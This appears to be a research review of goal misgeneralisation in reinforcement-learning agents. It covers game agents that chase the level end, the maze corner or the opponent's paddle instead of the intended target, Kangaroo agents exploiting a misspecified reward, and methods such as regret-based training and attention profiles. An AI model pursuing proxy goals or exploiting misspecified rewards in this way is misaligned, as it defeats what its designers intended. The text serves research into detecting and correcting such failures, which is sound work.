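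In another of the team's games, the agent's behaviour was closer to human distraction. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test, the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it wasted the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

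The link between keys and reward was less exact here, because picking up a key led to a reward only later, when the agent opened a chest. Reward history may have made keys more attractive, or the agent may have found "collect keys" easier to learn than "collect only as many keys as you need". The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no comparison agent that saw as many keys without needing them.

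### A preference for places

In Procgen's maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns a reward by reaching cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. As in CoinRun, the agent had learned to follow a position when it could have learned to follow an object.

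Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) found a similar bias in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the upper right, and varied the region's size. They report that the agents always learned a location rather than a feature of the cheese, whichever training method they used. They suggest three reasons: position may be simpler to learn, the cheese may not be salient to the agent, or the game may provide clearer information about position, as coordinates.

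They didn't test these reasons against each other. The third is doubtful because agents in this game normally see an image of the maze, not a list of coordinates. The second is more plausible because the image is only 64 pixels wide and each square in a large maze is two or three pixels across, so the cheese must be tiny.

But poor visibility can't be the whole explanation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simpler mazes in which the agent received a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a blurred picture, so the cheese could not fade into the background or disappear when the image shrank. Agents that had nearly always found cheese in the corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere.

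"Always" also seems too strong. When the training region is larger, the cheese is often a few squares away from the corner, so an agent that goes only to the corner sometimes misses it and is rewarded less often than one that goes to the cheese. As the region grew, Nait El Barj and Sautory's agents did better with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, which suggests they were learning something about the cheese as well as its usual location.

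### Yellow, or shaped like a line?

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so that position would not affect the later choice. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, so they appeared to have learned about colour and not shape. In an earlier version, agents trained to find a yellow gem also chose a yellow star over a red gem.

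Yellow and the line shape had the same reward history during training, so again something else must have favoured colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found a more specific explanation than colour being easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixels, while a network has to work out shape from several pixels.

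The original test was flawed because the agent often couldn't see the red line, and so couldn't choose it. When the game shrank its picture to the agent's 64-pixel view, the line disappeared completely in about half of the levels, while the gem disappeared in only about a fifth. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the line's.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore made a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and had matching colours. The maze had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train 100 agents, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the levels it sees. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels.

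The test measured competence and preference separately. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had been looking for yellow, changing the line from red to green should not have made them choose the line.

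The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in blue. The agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. If this explanation is right, we should expect the following results on a black background.

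| Choice in the test | An agent that uses the red channel | An agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Red line, which looks just like the training object | Yellow gem, because the red line is invisible |
| Green line or yellow gem | Yellow gem, because the green line is invisible | Green line, which looks just like the training object |
| Red line or green line | Red line | Green line |

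The same agent can thus seem to follow shape in one test and colour in another. With black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred the red line as preferred the green one, though many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected from the table. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

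Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was informative. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line, which looks the same as a red one in that channel, and a red gem. They expected the agents to choose the line, but only about half did. They could not explain this, so colour and shape may matter in ways that the channel account does not cover.

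The uneven result in the original game may have come from its backgrounds, whose textures contained different amounts of red, green and blue. This could have made the line easier to find in one channel than in another. When the researchers made the backgrounds black, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. So physical salience may have influenced which channel most agents used, although the channel an individual agent used depended on chance.

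Chance also produced some very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Researchers who had trained only that agent might have misjudged what such agents generally learn.

These results make it harder to study how reward shapes what machines attend to. A person would describe the rewarded feature as yellow or a line, but many of the agents seem to have followed a bright mark in one colour channel. A researcher who labels features by how they look to people may think that an agent's preference has changed when it is still following the same feature.

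### Moving the cheese inside a network

When an agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, its behaviour alone can't show whether it failed to detect the cheese or detected it and went to the corner anyway. To find out, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

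The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separated at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was fewer steps away or closer to the corner. Straight-line distance also seemed to matter, even after they accounted for the number of steps.

An efficient planner should ignore straight-line distance, because walls can make a nearby object a long walk away. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese close by activates the agent's pursuit of it, which would resemble the way a salient object draws a person's attention. The evidence for this is modest. A model using three distances predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes, and removing the straight-line distance to the cheese reduced its accuracy only to 81.7%. Some similar agents trained with other regions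 did not show the effect.

To find out how the network represented the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, which are grids of numbers representing patterns the network has learned rather than colours. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when it moved.

Because a correlation like this doesn't show that the network uses the information, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes separated changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influenced the agent's moves largely by carrying the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carried something else too.

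The team set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one of these channels, to 5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if cheese were there. It was harder to send the agent far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing any of the 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

In another test, the researchers measured how the layer's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. It often behaved just as it did when the maze had no cheese, so the subtraction probably made the cheese harder for the network to detect rather than reducing how much the agent valued it. Adding the difference, which might have been expected to strengthen the pursuit of cheese, had no effect.

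So this agent could register the cheese and still go to the corner, unlike the CoinRun agents that seemed not to represent the coin. A plausible explanation is the difference in training. The coin never moved, so an agent could ignore it without losing reward. But the cheese moved within a small region, so its exact position was useful even though the corner was a good place to start looking.

The experiment shows that the cheese channels affect behaviour, but not that reward created them, because it had no comparison agent that saw the same cheese and was rewarded for something else.

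### Breaking the tie

If equal reward histories let an agent learn the wrong goal, designers can make them unequal by moving the coin in some training levels. But they have to know which features to separate, and they need enough levels that separate them.

The share of levels needed to correct the wrong goal varies between games, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this share in three simple mazes. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The share was similar in a game with keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, agents stopped following the dish once the cheese was away from it in about 1% of levels.

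Because rare levels barely affect the average return that ordinary training tries to raise, the researchers used a different objective. It is based on regret, which is the gap between what an agent earns in a level $\theta$ and what the best possible policy would earn:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, even if those levels are rare.

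The team proved that this objective prevents goal misgeneralisation if training comes close enough to achieving it. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training ends within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average after any change in how often the levels occur.

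A second process searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent more on them. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels, all the regret-based methods produced agents that followed the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The best method also made small edits to difficult levels and was given the highest possible score for each level. It worked in all three games even at the lowest non-zero share tested, 0.001%.

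That method used the best possible score, which designers usually don't know. Without it, the training process has to estimate that score from what the agent has achieved. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely scored well by chance when chests were scarce, so these estimates were too low, and the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to find or create those levels.

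Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to use a language model to resolve the ambiguity between the cheese and its location. They paused training after two-thirds of the planned steps and gave GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response identified that the two goals were indistinguishable. They then recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese in other places, used GPT-4 to choose the better of two routes, and trained a new reward function on its choices. They resumed training in the original mazes with that reward.

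Agents trained this way did better in the test for seven of the ten region sizes. They did no better when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, as the argument from equal histories implies. Even if the reward function distinguishes cheese from corner, agents can't learn the difference in mazes where the two always coincide.

A person can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent images from 50 levels with moved coins, but no rewards. Their company's proprietary method produced two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at example images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of the two goals, it collected the coin in 65.42%.

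Designers may not know in advance which new situations will separate the goals, so Trinh and colleagues instead let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help when a situation seemed unfamiliar. This consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, since an agent that doesn't represent the coin has no internal sign that the coin has moved.

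## Pong and Breakout agents: what reward makes them watch

The CoinRun experiments did not compare agents that saw the same objects but earned rewards for different ones. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) came close to such a comparison in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They also followed their agents through training, whereas most researchers compute saliency maps only for finished agents.

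### From pixels to objects

The team's main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and works backwards. Each neuron has a relevance score, which it divides among the neurons that fed into it:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

$R_j$ is the score of neuron $j$, $R_i$ is the score of neuron $i$ in the layer before, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ contributed to $j$. If a neuron has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. Repeating this step back through the layers gives every pixel on the screen a score.

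Scores for single pixels are noisy, and people easily read stories into them. The team therefore added up the scores of all the pixels in each object. For an object $o$, the total is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R_p^{(k)}(x),$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 game images and $k$ runs over the neurons in the last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the relevance. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. The images stayed the same throughout training, so any change in the totals had to come from the network's weights.

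The researchers call these totals an attention profile, but it measures only how much the output depends on each object. They report it as shares, so a rise in one object's share tends to lower the others.

### Two balls, different rewards

The team built three versions of Pong with the same kind of graphics.

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | Absent |
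| Distractor | As in Baseline | No reward |
| Dual | As in Baseline | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |

In the two-ball versions, both balls left the centre towards the same side, one moving up and the other down, so the agent had to choose which to reach first. All the agents learned by A2C, which trains an actor and a critic, as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does.

The ten agents tracked in each of the three versions relied first on the displayed scores, then on the moving balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late in training on their own paddle. This last change coincided with better play. By the end, Baseline and Distractor agents relied mostly on the first ball, while Dual agents relied mostly on the second.

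To see how consistent the difference was, Beylier and colleagues compared the final profiles of 50 agents per version. They measured the distance between every pair of profiles from the two versions with two balls, ranked the distances, and calculated

$$R=\frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}-\bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{between}}$ is the average rank for pairs from different versions, $\bar r_{\text{within}}$ is the average for pairs from the same version, and $n$ is the number of agents, here 100. A value of 0 means no separation and 1 means that every pair from different versions is further apart than every pair from the same version. The result was 0.97, with p = 0.01, the smallest value that the team's 99 random shuffles could give. The two groups of profiles were therefore almost completely distinct, although $R$ doesn't show how large the difference in reliance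 was.

The profiles also matched the agents' behaviour. The team gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball with the larger share in their version's profile. Distractor agents still sometimes went for the second ball, which had never earned them any reward.

### How much of the difference came from reward

This is better evidence than anything in CoinRun that reward shapes what an agent relies on. If agents had relied on the second ball only because it was easier to learn about, Distractor agents should have relied on it too.

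But the versions also differed in how the second ball moved. It bounced off the opponent's paddle in the Distractor version and passed through it in the Dual version. A Dual agent earned a point whenever it hit the second ball, but to score with the first ball, it had to get that ball past an opponent that always followed it. Dual agents may have preferred the second ball because it gave reward more often, which would fit Langosco and colleagues' expectation that agents learn goals that bring frequent reward.

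Another problem is that the opponent's paddle always moved to the height of the first ball, so an agent could judge that ball's height from the paddle. To hit the second ball, it had to rely on the ball itself. This may have raised the second ball's share in the Dual version, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because Distractor agents could also use the paddle this way and still relied heavily on the first ball.

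Reward history can't explain why Distractor agents also gave some weight to the second ball. A likelier reason is that the two balls looked alike to the agents, which saw the game in shades of grey. One ball was light grey and the other yellow, but the usual conversion formula gives them brightnesses of 236 and 226 on a scale from 0 to 255. What an agent learned about the first ball could easily have carried over to the second.

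The similarity also weakens one of the team's controls, because swapping the colours changed very little of what the agents saw. The team trained 20 new agents per version with the colours swapped, found the same preferences, and took this as evidence that the agents weren't just following a colour.

The profile also can't distinguish noticing a ball from valuing it, because the team measured the profile at the last layer that the actor and the critic share. A ball's large share may reflect its use in choosing moves, in predicting reward, or in both.

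The comparison with human capture is limited mainly because no agent had its reward changed midway through training. A Dual agent still earned reward for hitting the second ball, so following it was useful. To test whether an agent would keep relying on the second ball after it stopped being useful, researchers would have to stop rewarding hits on it and let the agent continue learning.

### When the source of reward moved

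In another of the team's experiments, an agent's main source of reward did shift during training, although the reward rule stayed the same. The agent controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and had to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. It received images and proprioception, which is information about the position and movement of its own joints and muscles.

Early in training, most of the agent's reward came from moving the hand towards the joystick, and the agent relied increasingly on proprioception. Once it could reach the joystick, more of the reward came from parking the car, and it shifted to relying on vision. The average over three agents showed this shift.

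The agents showed nothing like the lag that Liao and Anderson reported in people, whose attention was slow to follow a change in which colour was rewarded. However, the old source of information didn't become a distraction, because the agent still needed its arm to steer. The agents may also have turned to vision simply because parking a car requires seeing where it is.

The same simulated arm also had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so after checking the screen the agent could find them by the feel of its arm, and it relied more on proprioception than on vision. Either strategy could have earned the reward, as in CoinRun. When Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, these agents relied more on seeing the buttons than ten trained with fixed buttons did (p = 0.009). But the agents with moving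 buttons did very badly, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so they are a poor example of how a competent agent uses vision.

### Breakout agents that depended on the bricks

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on this game with four learning methods and the same reward. A2C and PPO learn from recent experience and then discard it. DQN (deep Q-network) and its variant QR-DQN learn to predict the return from each action. They keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly.

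At first, all the agents came to rely less on the bricks and the on-screen score and more on the ball and the paddle, before their play noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached scores of around 400, so comparing their scores alone would not have revealed this difference. DQN agents reached only about 200.

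The team then changed the colour of the bricks without further training and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

For DQN and QR-DQN, this approached −1 during training, meaning the agents lost almost all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the four agents. The profile had correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable.

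Every agent got its reward from bricks, so the reward rule can't explain why only some came to depend on them. Beylier and colleagues suggest that replay is partly responsible, because it lets an agent learn many times from rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of bricks. To test this, they varied the number of stored experiences from 100 to 1,000,000, with three agents for each size. Large buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new brick colours, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

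The experiment shows that buffer size matters, but not that rare events are the reason, since a larger buffer also holds older and more varied images of the wall. The idea is still interesting because a replay buffer records an agent's past, including its rewards, and the agent keeps learning from that record after its behaviour has changed.

Other agents with replay buffers don't always depend on brick colour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several types of trained agent on altered Atari games. When they made all the bricks red, their DQN agents' score rose from 123 to 144, well within the margin of error. The score of another variant, i-DQN, fell from 259 to 103. The two teams' agents differed in their training, and the new brick colours may have differed too, so we can't conclude that replay generally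 makes agents depend on the colour of what they hit.

### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

An agent can also learn to rely on something not directly connected to reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that Pong agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own.

This was discovered in Pong with agents designed to be easy to inspect. Such an agent receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In one game position, the questions were about the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly involved the ball.

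This happens because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that lined up with the opponent's paddle therefore earned nearly the same reward as one that lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been more reliable to follow.

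Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. Both the inspectable agents and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing for the right reasons.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes earlier signs of this problem. Its agents learned against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and they often won with the full 21 points. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random. The paper suggests that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

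Agents don't need to see the opponent to play Pong well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their agents, the agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hid both the opponent's paddle and the scores during training, and its agent learned to track only the ball.

Changing the reward also seems to work. Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, mainly to speed up learning, and noticed that it no longer relied on the opponent. They mention this only briefly and give no figures. If the result holds up, it is a direct example of reward shifting an agent's reliance from one visible cue to another, since the agent could still see the opponent.

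### Wrong goal or lost competence?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment and compare it with CoinRun. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a collection of altered Atari games, uses "goal misgeneralisation" to mean shortcut learning in reinforcement learning, where an agent exploits a superficial pattern in its training. But under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent must still pursue some goal capably, and a Pong agent that plays no better than random doesn't seem to.

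Blüml and colleagues address part of this problem by making games easier instead of harder. An agent that fails at a harder game may have learned the right thing but not well enough. If it fails at an easier one, it was probably relying on something other than what the game requires. To check that the altered games were easier, the team had 128 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and an altered version. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two, slightly in one and clearly in the other.

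The table shows typical scores for three kinds of agent. IMPALA is a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Its agents had a more complex network than the DQN agents.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop, so crossing the road is easy | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
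| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

The failures probably have different causes. When the ball and paddle turn red in Breakout, the agent still has reason to hit the ball. The simplest explanation is that its network no longer recognises them, which is a loss of competence. The failure also shows that the PPO agents, which were barely affected by a change in the bricks, were not robust to colour changes in general.

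Kangaroo's reward is badly specified. The player is supposed to climb to a captive young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but Delfosse and colleagues note that punching monkeys earns more. Agents therefore tend to stay at the bottom and fight, which is the right policy for the reward they received. When the monkeys are removed, the agents lose their main source of points but still don't climb to the top, even though the route is now safe.

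The Pong agent is harder to classify. It may have learned the goal of staying level with the opponent, or it may have the right goal, returning the ball, but judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which is a bad source of information. Either kind of agent would behave the same way in the original game and lose when the opponent stands still.

Researchers can't settle this from scores alone, but the agent's movements could provide evidence. If its paddle stays level with the motionless opponent while the ball goes past, the agent is competently following the wrong object. If the paddle wanders, the agent has probably lost its competence. An agent that follows the opponent might still be trying to return the ball, so researchers would also need to look inside the network, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze agent.

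Experiments like this are becoming easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026) offers rebuilt Atari games that run quickly on modern hardware and are easy to modify, partly so that researchers can study shortcut learning by changing the games in controlled ways.

### How far to trust saliency maps

The saliency maps that missed the Pong shortcut illustrate a wider criticism. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three had further experimental support.

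Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game. The best known concerns Breakout, where a player can dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the highlighting weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right, so it depended on where the tunnel was and not just on there being one.

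In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. When the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, the agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The saliency maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play. Enemies close to the agent seemed more salient than distant ones, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps.

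Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by experiment. Beylier and colleagues designed their method partly in response. They add up pixels by object so that they can compare numbers rather than interpret pictures, and they use fixed images to separate what an agent learns from what happens to be on the screen.

Comparing agents trained on similar images also reduces the bias from object size. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong substantially raised its share even before training, so one object may have a larger share than another only because it is bigger. Comparing the same ball's share in two versions of the game is fairer.

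They repeated the main analyses with three other saliency methods: one based on gradients, one that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and one that blurs small areas and records the effect. In Pong, all three methods put more than 60% of the total saliency on the background. They still agreed, though less clearly, on which ball the agents relied on most in each version. In Breakout, they also confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

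Agreement between the methods is reassuring, but they could all miss the same thing, because they estimate how much an object matters without showing what the agent uses it for. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle to find the ball could have the same profile as one that watches it to plan a shot the opponent can't reach. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the screen into objects may also hide relations such as distance and speed, and the distance between the paddles revealed the Pong shortcut.

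Their conclusions are therefore strongest where they altered the game, as they did by changing the bricks' colour. The evidence from the two balls is weaker, because the choice test changed the balls' positions but never removed one. Deleting the unrewarded ball from the Distractor game would show whether the agents' remaining reliance on it was lowering their scores.

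## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

In a human capture experiment, a colour is rewarded in the first phase and no longer rewarded in the second. The Pong agents' training had no such phases, but an experiment reported in May 2026 came much closer to this design. Researchers trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, then trained many of them to reach another kind, and looked at what the agents pursued afterwards.

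### Twelve objects and 298 agents

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and the object it had to reach started in random empty squares, so it would not have worked to go to a fixed corner, as some earlier maze agents did. Each square was 16 pixels wide in the agent's view, which kept the objects from being as tiny as the cheese in the Procgen maze.

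The objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), making 12 combinations. Red and blue each used a single colour channel, which avoided the ambiguity of yellow. The walls were also black.

Some agents trained on only one object. Others then trained on a new object in a second stage, starting with the network from the first stage. In some versions, the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. All the agents trained with PPO, the method used for the CoinRun agents, and had the same kind of network, with 4.8 million weights.

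After training, the researchers offered each of 298 agents a choice between two objects. They used 24 objects, some with a colour (green) or shape (circle or hollow diamond) that had not appeared as a goal in training. For each of the 276 possible pairs, they recorded how often the agent reached one object, the other or neither.

### Consistent preferences

An agent could in principle choose a red ring over a blue cross, a blue cross over a black plus, and a black plus over a red ring. It would then make little sense to say how much it valued any of them. To check, the researchers gave every object an Elo score for each agent, as chess federations do for players. If two objects have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A with probability

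$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}} .$$

When object A scores 400 points higher than the other object, the agent chooses A about 91% of the time. The researchers treated going to neither object as another competitor and set its score to zero, so the agent tends to leave alone any object with a negative score.

They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairings and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairings, so most of each agent's choices fit a single ranking. On average, agents ignored most objects, so they had not simply learned to approach anything that wasn't a wall. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object.

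The researchers estimated how much an agent valued a feature, such as red, by averaging over the objects that had it. Shape usually mattered more than colour to agents trained in one stage without distractors. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least, perhaps because black objects looked like bits of wall. The researchers attribute the preference for shape to a known tendency of image-processing networks to rely on it. But Langosco and colleagues' agents had seemed to favour colour over shape, which suggests that the choice of objects matters too.

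Two of the agents show that a feature's reward history is not enough to predict how much an agent will value it. One trained on a red cross and the other on a red diamond, so red was present whenever either agent reached its goal. Yet the first strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the second strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. This resembles overshadowing, in which the more conspicuous of two features that appear together becomes more strongly associated with the reward.

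### What happened to the old goal

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses, but it also kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, which had earned no reward during the second stage. The researchers call this value persistence.

To test whether the effect was general, the researchers compared agents whose training differed in one feature of the first goal. For example, they might compare the value of blue in an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross with its value in an agent trained on a black diamond and then a red cross. Across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher values than they did in agents that had never trained on them.

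The early goal also affected what agents learned next. When an agent trained on a red diamond moved on to a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Likewise, on average across many pairs of goals, a feature shared by both goals gained value, and the new feature paired with it in the second stage gained less than usual. The researchers call the first effect value strengthening and the second value inhibition.

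The training curves suggest a simple reason for the inhibition. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal. An agent that reaches red crosses by looking for red gains little by learning about crosses. A general loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network less able to learn anything new, can't easily explain the inhibition. The comparison agents had also been trained in two stages, but their first goal didn't share a feature with the second.

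Reward history can affect the outcome here in a way it could not in CoinRun, where the coin and the end of the level had equal reward histories. In the second stage of the maze experiment, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" also earn the same reward, but the agent has already been rewarded for going to red things in the first stage, and that history leads it to favour red. If the designers had wanted the agent to look for crosses, they would have got one that looked mainly for red, even though every reward in the second stage was correct.

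### Predicting preferences from training

The researchers also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the goals it trained on. The method, which they call latent policy gradients, simulates ten numbers, as many as there are features, rather than the network's millions of weights. It trains these numbers on the goals in the same order as the agent.

A list $\phi$ describes each object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The model gives it the value

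$$v=\phi\cdot S\,w ,$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers that change during training and $S$ is a table called the saliency matrix. The matrix determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}} .$$

The simulated training increases $P$, plus a bonus for some randomness whose size is $\tau$. The update to $w$ is proportional to

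$$(1-\tau v)\,P(1-P)\,S^{\top}\phi .$$

This becomes zero when $v=1/\tau$, so each stage moves the value of its goal towards the same target. If training continues until the value gets there, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S\,w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\;S^{\top}\phi .$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its target, and the rest of the formula divides that gap among the features. Geometrically, the formula is a projection that moves $w$ by the shortest route to a point where the current goal has its target value. Old values survive because the formula leaves $w$ unchanged in every other direction.

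Suppose, for example, that all features are equally salient and don't affect one another, so $S$ is the identity matrix. All values start at 0 and the target is 2. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. When the agent moves on to a red cross, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red. This is 1 short of the target, so red and cross gain 0.5 each. If the agent had started with the red cross, they would have gained 1 each.

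| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

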